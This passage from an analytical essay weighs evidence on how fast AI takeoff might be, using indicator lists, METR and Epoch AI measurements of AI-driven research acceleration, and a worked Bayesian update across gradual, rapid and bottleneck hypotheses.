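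Observers may gain more than the disputants. Someone who has defended a theory in public for fifteen years has a lot to lose by abandoning it, while a reader or an official who has to plan for AI hasn't taken a side yet and can use a clear account of how the two theories differ. Koçak and colleagues designed PEEL for such people. It is not yet known whether it helps them, because the study measured what the podcast guests disagreed about but didn't test whether readers of the results made better judgements.

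Observers can most easily use commitments that disputants make in advance. In his post about the olympiad, Christiano named an event, gave it a probability, and stated what he would believe about takeoff if it happened. The event turned out to be a poor test of his theory, but three years later anyone could look up what he had said and check whether he had changed his mind by as much as he promised.

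## Which observations could tell the takeoff hypotheses apart?

Christiano's olympiad bet was a single indicator that two people agreed on. In the indicators technique, an analyst lists the events to expect under each hypothesis and returns to the list at regular intervals to see which have happened. For takeoff, a useful entry has four parts:

1. an observation that people on both sides would score the same way
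2. a deadline
3. the probability of seeing it by then if the hypothesis is true
4. the probability of seeing it by then under each rival hypothesis

It is easy to forget to record how probable an observation is under each hypothesis. Without those probabilities, "AI will do better on tests next year" could go on every hypothesis's list of indicators. Randolph Pherson, who wrote the 2010 handbook with Heuer, wants an indicator to be unique to one hypothesis. Few observations about AI meet that standard, but an analyst who has written down the probabilities can still learn from one that is three times as likely under one hypothesis as under another. It is also evidence when a predicted event doesn't happen by its deadline.

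Calendar dates are awkward deadlines for testing the three hypotheses, because the hypotheses are about how long takeoff lasts and takeoff doesn't seem to have started. Someone who expects a ten-month takeoff in the 2040s would fail any test set for 2027 without being wrong about speed. A better deadline starts from an event, such as "within a year of a leading company handing most of its research to AI". Until that happens, the available figures mostly show whether the feedback loop is getting stronger.

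The table gives a rough reading of what each position predicts for five measurements.

| Measurement | Gradual | Rapid | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete | Doubling time shortens slowly | Doubling time shortens sharply once AI does most research | Doubling time lengthens |
| Speed-up of research at Anthropic | Rises over years | Rises many-fold within months | Levels off |
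| AI's scores on Epoch AI's own work | Climb steadily | Climb suddenly, perhaps late | Stall below an employee's standard |
| Scientists' backlog of untested ideas | Grows for now | Grows for now | Keeps growing |
| Effect of AI on US output | Large before the strongest AI arrives | Small until very late | Small |

There seems to be no controlled experiment on whether indicator lists improve warning, and they weren't among the three techniques that Coulthart's review supported. Even with a list, analysts can misread the signs. In early October 1973, Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian troops and bridging equipment gather at the Suez Canal, which would be on any list of signs of an attack. Its analysts explained the movements as an exercise, and Egypt attacked on 6 October.

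### Longer tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models can now do tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These figures are consistent with all three positions, since even someone who expects bottlenecks may expect fast growth until they take effect.

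A change in the doubling time would better distinguish the hypotheses. If it went back to seven months, the average for 2019–2025, models a year from now could complete tasks of about 90 hours. At 3.6 months they could complete tasks of about 270 hours, and at two months about 1,700, which is most of a working year. A result near 90 hours would favour a bottleneck and one near 1,700 a rapid takeoff, as long as METR could measure the difference.

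It may be hard to tell the takeoff hypotheses apart by measuring time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, discusses an earlier METR estimate that put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly everything in the set of tasks. With an interval that wide, nobody can reliably tell a time horizon of 90 hours from one of 270.

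Cotra had forecast in January that the figure would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40. Seven weeks later, after the Opus result, she concluded that this was much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her original median, but it had added harder tasks by then, so the forecast is difficult to score.

Some of METR's newer tasks call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit a lasting bottleneck in research judgement, but they also fit a rapid takeoff that hasn't begun. The next round should be more informative, because if METR's staff found half the designs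 useful within a year, the bottleneck position would lose one of its better arguments.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Sarma and colleagues consider the acceleration of AI R&D the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in ability. The fullest attempt to measure it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise its staff. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

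Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, as its main estimate, that scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4.

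If the doubling is real, it is evidence against a bottleneck that already keeps AI from speeding up research much. It doesn't distinguish gradual from rapid takeoff, because Christiano expects such a doubling on a gradual path, and a rapid takeoff would also pass through one before a much larger increase. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

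The cause of the acceleration matters as well. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks instead at the chips a company uses for experiments. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy more of them. Tadepalli uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to

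labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

To double progress through labour alone, the company needs about 3.5 times as much labour. If it also doubles its compute for experiments, it needs only twice as much labour. Labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is below 50%. If that is right, further acceleration would depend heavily on getting more chips, as many people who believe in bottlenecks would expect.

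Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has doubled overall progress. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before. Experiments need chips as well as people, so on a simple model the gain per researcher must be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which raises the required gain to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain for researchers only doubled progress, so a count of how much research AI has automated could greatly overstate the effect on output.

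### A result with a probability attached

The AI Futures Project had published forecasts for this indicator less than three months before METR's assessment. Its most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters read METR's findings as implying just that factor. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.)

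A result that a model gave less than 4% is bad for the model, but whether it is bad for the idea of a fast takeoff depends on what the rivals would have predicted. If the model gave 4% and a believer in bottlenecks would have given 1%, the result favours the model by four to one. But the 1% is invented, and nobody can calculate the real ratio without a recorded figure from the sceptics. Other forecasters also expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

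Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of their simulation that matched METR's estimate, which is a way of applying Bayes' theorem. They looked at when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The median date in those runs was February 2027. However, the runs come from the far tail of the results of a model that had just made a poor prediction, and the forecasters say they don't yet know what was wrong with it. Overall, they forecast that this milestone will probably arrive in 2027.

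They also calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. In April, Kokotajlo judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Some of the difference comes from developments since April, but he was also using a different measure. A forecaster who can choose the measure afterwards can make the same scenario look early or late.

### Work that a computer can't grade

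Epoch AI has tested models on the work its own staff do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, which six models attempted in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average. In the November round, which Hong (2026) covers in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the newest model from Anthropic scored 82% and OpenAI's newest scored 65%.

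None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees in either round, but the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. The average score is therefore a better indicator than whether a model meets the standard. The two newest models roughly tie on Epoch's index of general ability, so the index doesn't measure something that matters in real work. One jump by one company's model doesn't strongly favour any of the hypotheses. If scores stayed in the eighties for two years while the index kept rising, that would be good evidence for a bottleneck.

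OpenAI's internal figures are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the standard charts with OpenAI's estimates for its own work. Extrapolating from test scores, he finds that the best model on 1 September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

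One objection to Naam's comparison is that some real tasks are impossible, which could greatly shorten the measured task length. If a tenth were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But impossible tasks were presumably about as common in June as in October, so they don't obviously explain the slow growth. A widening gap between tests and real work is more likely under the bottleneck hypothesis than under either rival, which makes the comparison one of the more diagnostic pieces of evidence so far. However, it covers only a few months, and Anthropic has published no comparable data.

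### Backlogs and national output

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

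Research can speed up even as its backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, and with AI it thinks of twenty and tests twelve. Its backlog now grows four times as fast, but it also tests 50% more hypotheses. The survey also covers scientists in general, many of whom have to wait for cells to grow or equipment to become free. The equivalent for takeoff would be the queue of experiments waiting for chips at an AI company. If that queue kept getting longer while progress slowed, it would be strong evidence for a bottleneck.

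Hong and colleagues note that AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores. Even a precise measure of that effect would be hard to interpret today. A small effect fits slow growth in AI's abilities, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that businesses adopt technology slowly, and Yudkowsky's view that AI will hardly affect the economy until it is too late. Economic output can help tell these hypotheses apart only when it is considered together with AI's abilities. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before the strongest systems arrive. If a company automated all its research while world output was still growing at 3% a year, his version of gradual takeoff would be hard to defend.

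### One update, with assumed numbers

Suppose the indicator is that by the end of November 2027, an outside evaluator with access like METR's estimates that AI progress at a leading company is at least four times as fast as in 2024–2025. All the probabilities here are assumptions for illustration.

| | Gradual | Rapid | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of seeing the indicator | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
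| Probability if it appears | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Probability if it doesn't | 38% | 11% | 51% |

The last two rows follow from Bayes' theorem. The indicator separates gradual takeoff from a bottleneck well, with a likelihood ratio of 6. The ratio between rapid and gradual takeoff is only 2, which moves the odds from 1:2 to 1:1.

This calculation treats the evaluator's estimate as exact. Suppose instead that when the true speed-up is below four, the evaluator reports four or more 10% of the time. The chances of seeing the indicator under the three hypotheses become 0.37, 0.64 and 0.145, and seeing it lowers the probability of a bottleneck to 17% instead of 8%. A 10% error rate may be too low, since METR's estimate of the speed-up for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

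### Secret, saturated or redefined

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion, and the people who saw the evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Public models are a poor substitute because, as Mowshowitz points out, the acceleration is much easier to see when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released.

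Asking a company's staff doesn't solve the problem either. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked the company to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

Sarma and colleagues note that leading public tests often saturate within two years, after which they can't measure further progress. Developers also target the skills the tests measure. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

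*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a problem of units that would remain even if a test never saturated. An index that rises 10 points one year and 19 the next shows a 1.9-fold speedup in progress only if a point represents the same amount of ability throughout the scale, and no measure of AI has that property. People in the dispute can partly avoid this problem by naming concrete events, such as METR deciding to use a test designed by an AI.

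It can also be unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at AI-driven progress twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just under two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

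The policy also counts the threshold as met if Anthropic observes or expects this pace. Cotra thought on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Including expectations is sensible in a safety policy because it lets the company act early, but it makes the announcement weak evidence about takeoff, since the company can make it without having observed a doubling.

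OpenAI's milestones have a similar weakness. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This indicator has a date, but OpenAI will also judge for itself whether it has succeeded. Sarma and colleagues propose rethinking long timelines if AI "substantially" automates over half of AI research, but no one could use this trigger without a definition of "substantially".

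### A signal that comes too late

METR began its assessment at Anthropic on 12 August and published it on 5 November. An assessment that took that long would use up more than a quarter of a ten-month takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*. Cotra argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn that annual assessments would be too slow, and want companies to monitor automation continuously.

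The observations that best separate rapid from gradual takeoff come late, so faster monitoring can't fully remove the difficulty. Suppose research sped up from four times its old pace to twenty times within six months. That might be thirty times as probable under a rapid takeoff as under a gradual one, but by the time anyone confirmed it, a rapid takeoff would be well under way. Both hypotheses predict the earlier signs, such as a doubling of the pace.

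A government that waited for strong evidence could therefore wait too long, but it doesn't need strong evidence to take cheap precautions. If the loss from being caught unprepared would be twenty times the cost of preparing, and preparing would prevent that loss, then preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a rapid takeoff is above 5%. In the worked example, that chance was still 11% after the indicator had failed to appear.
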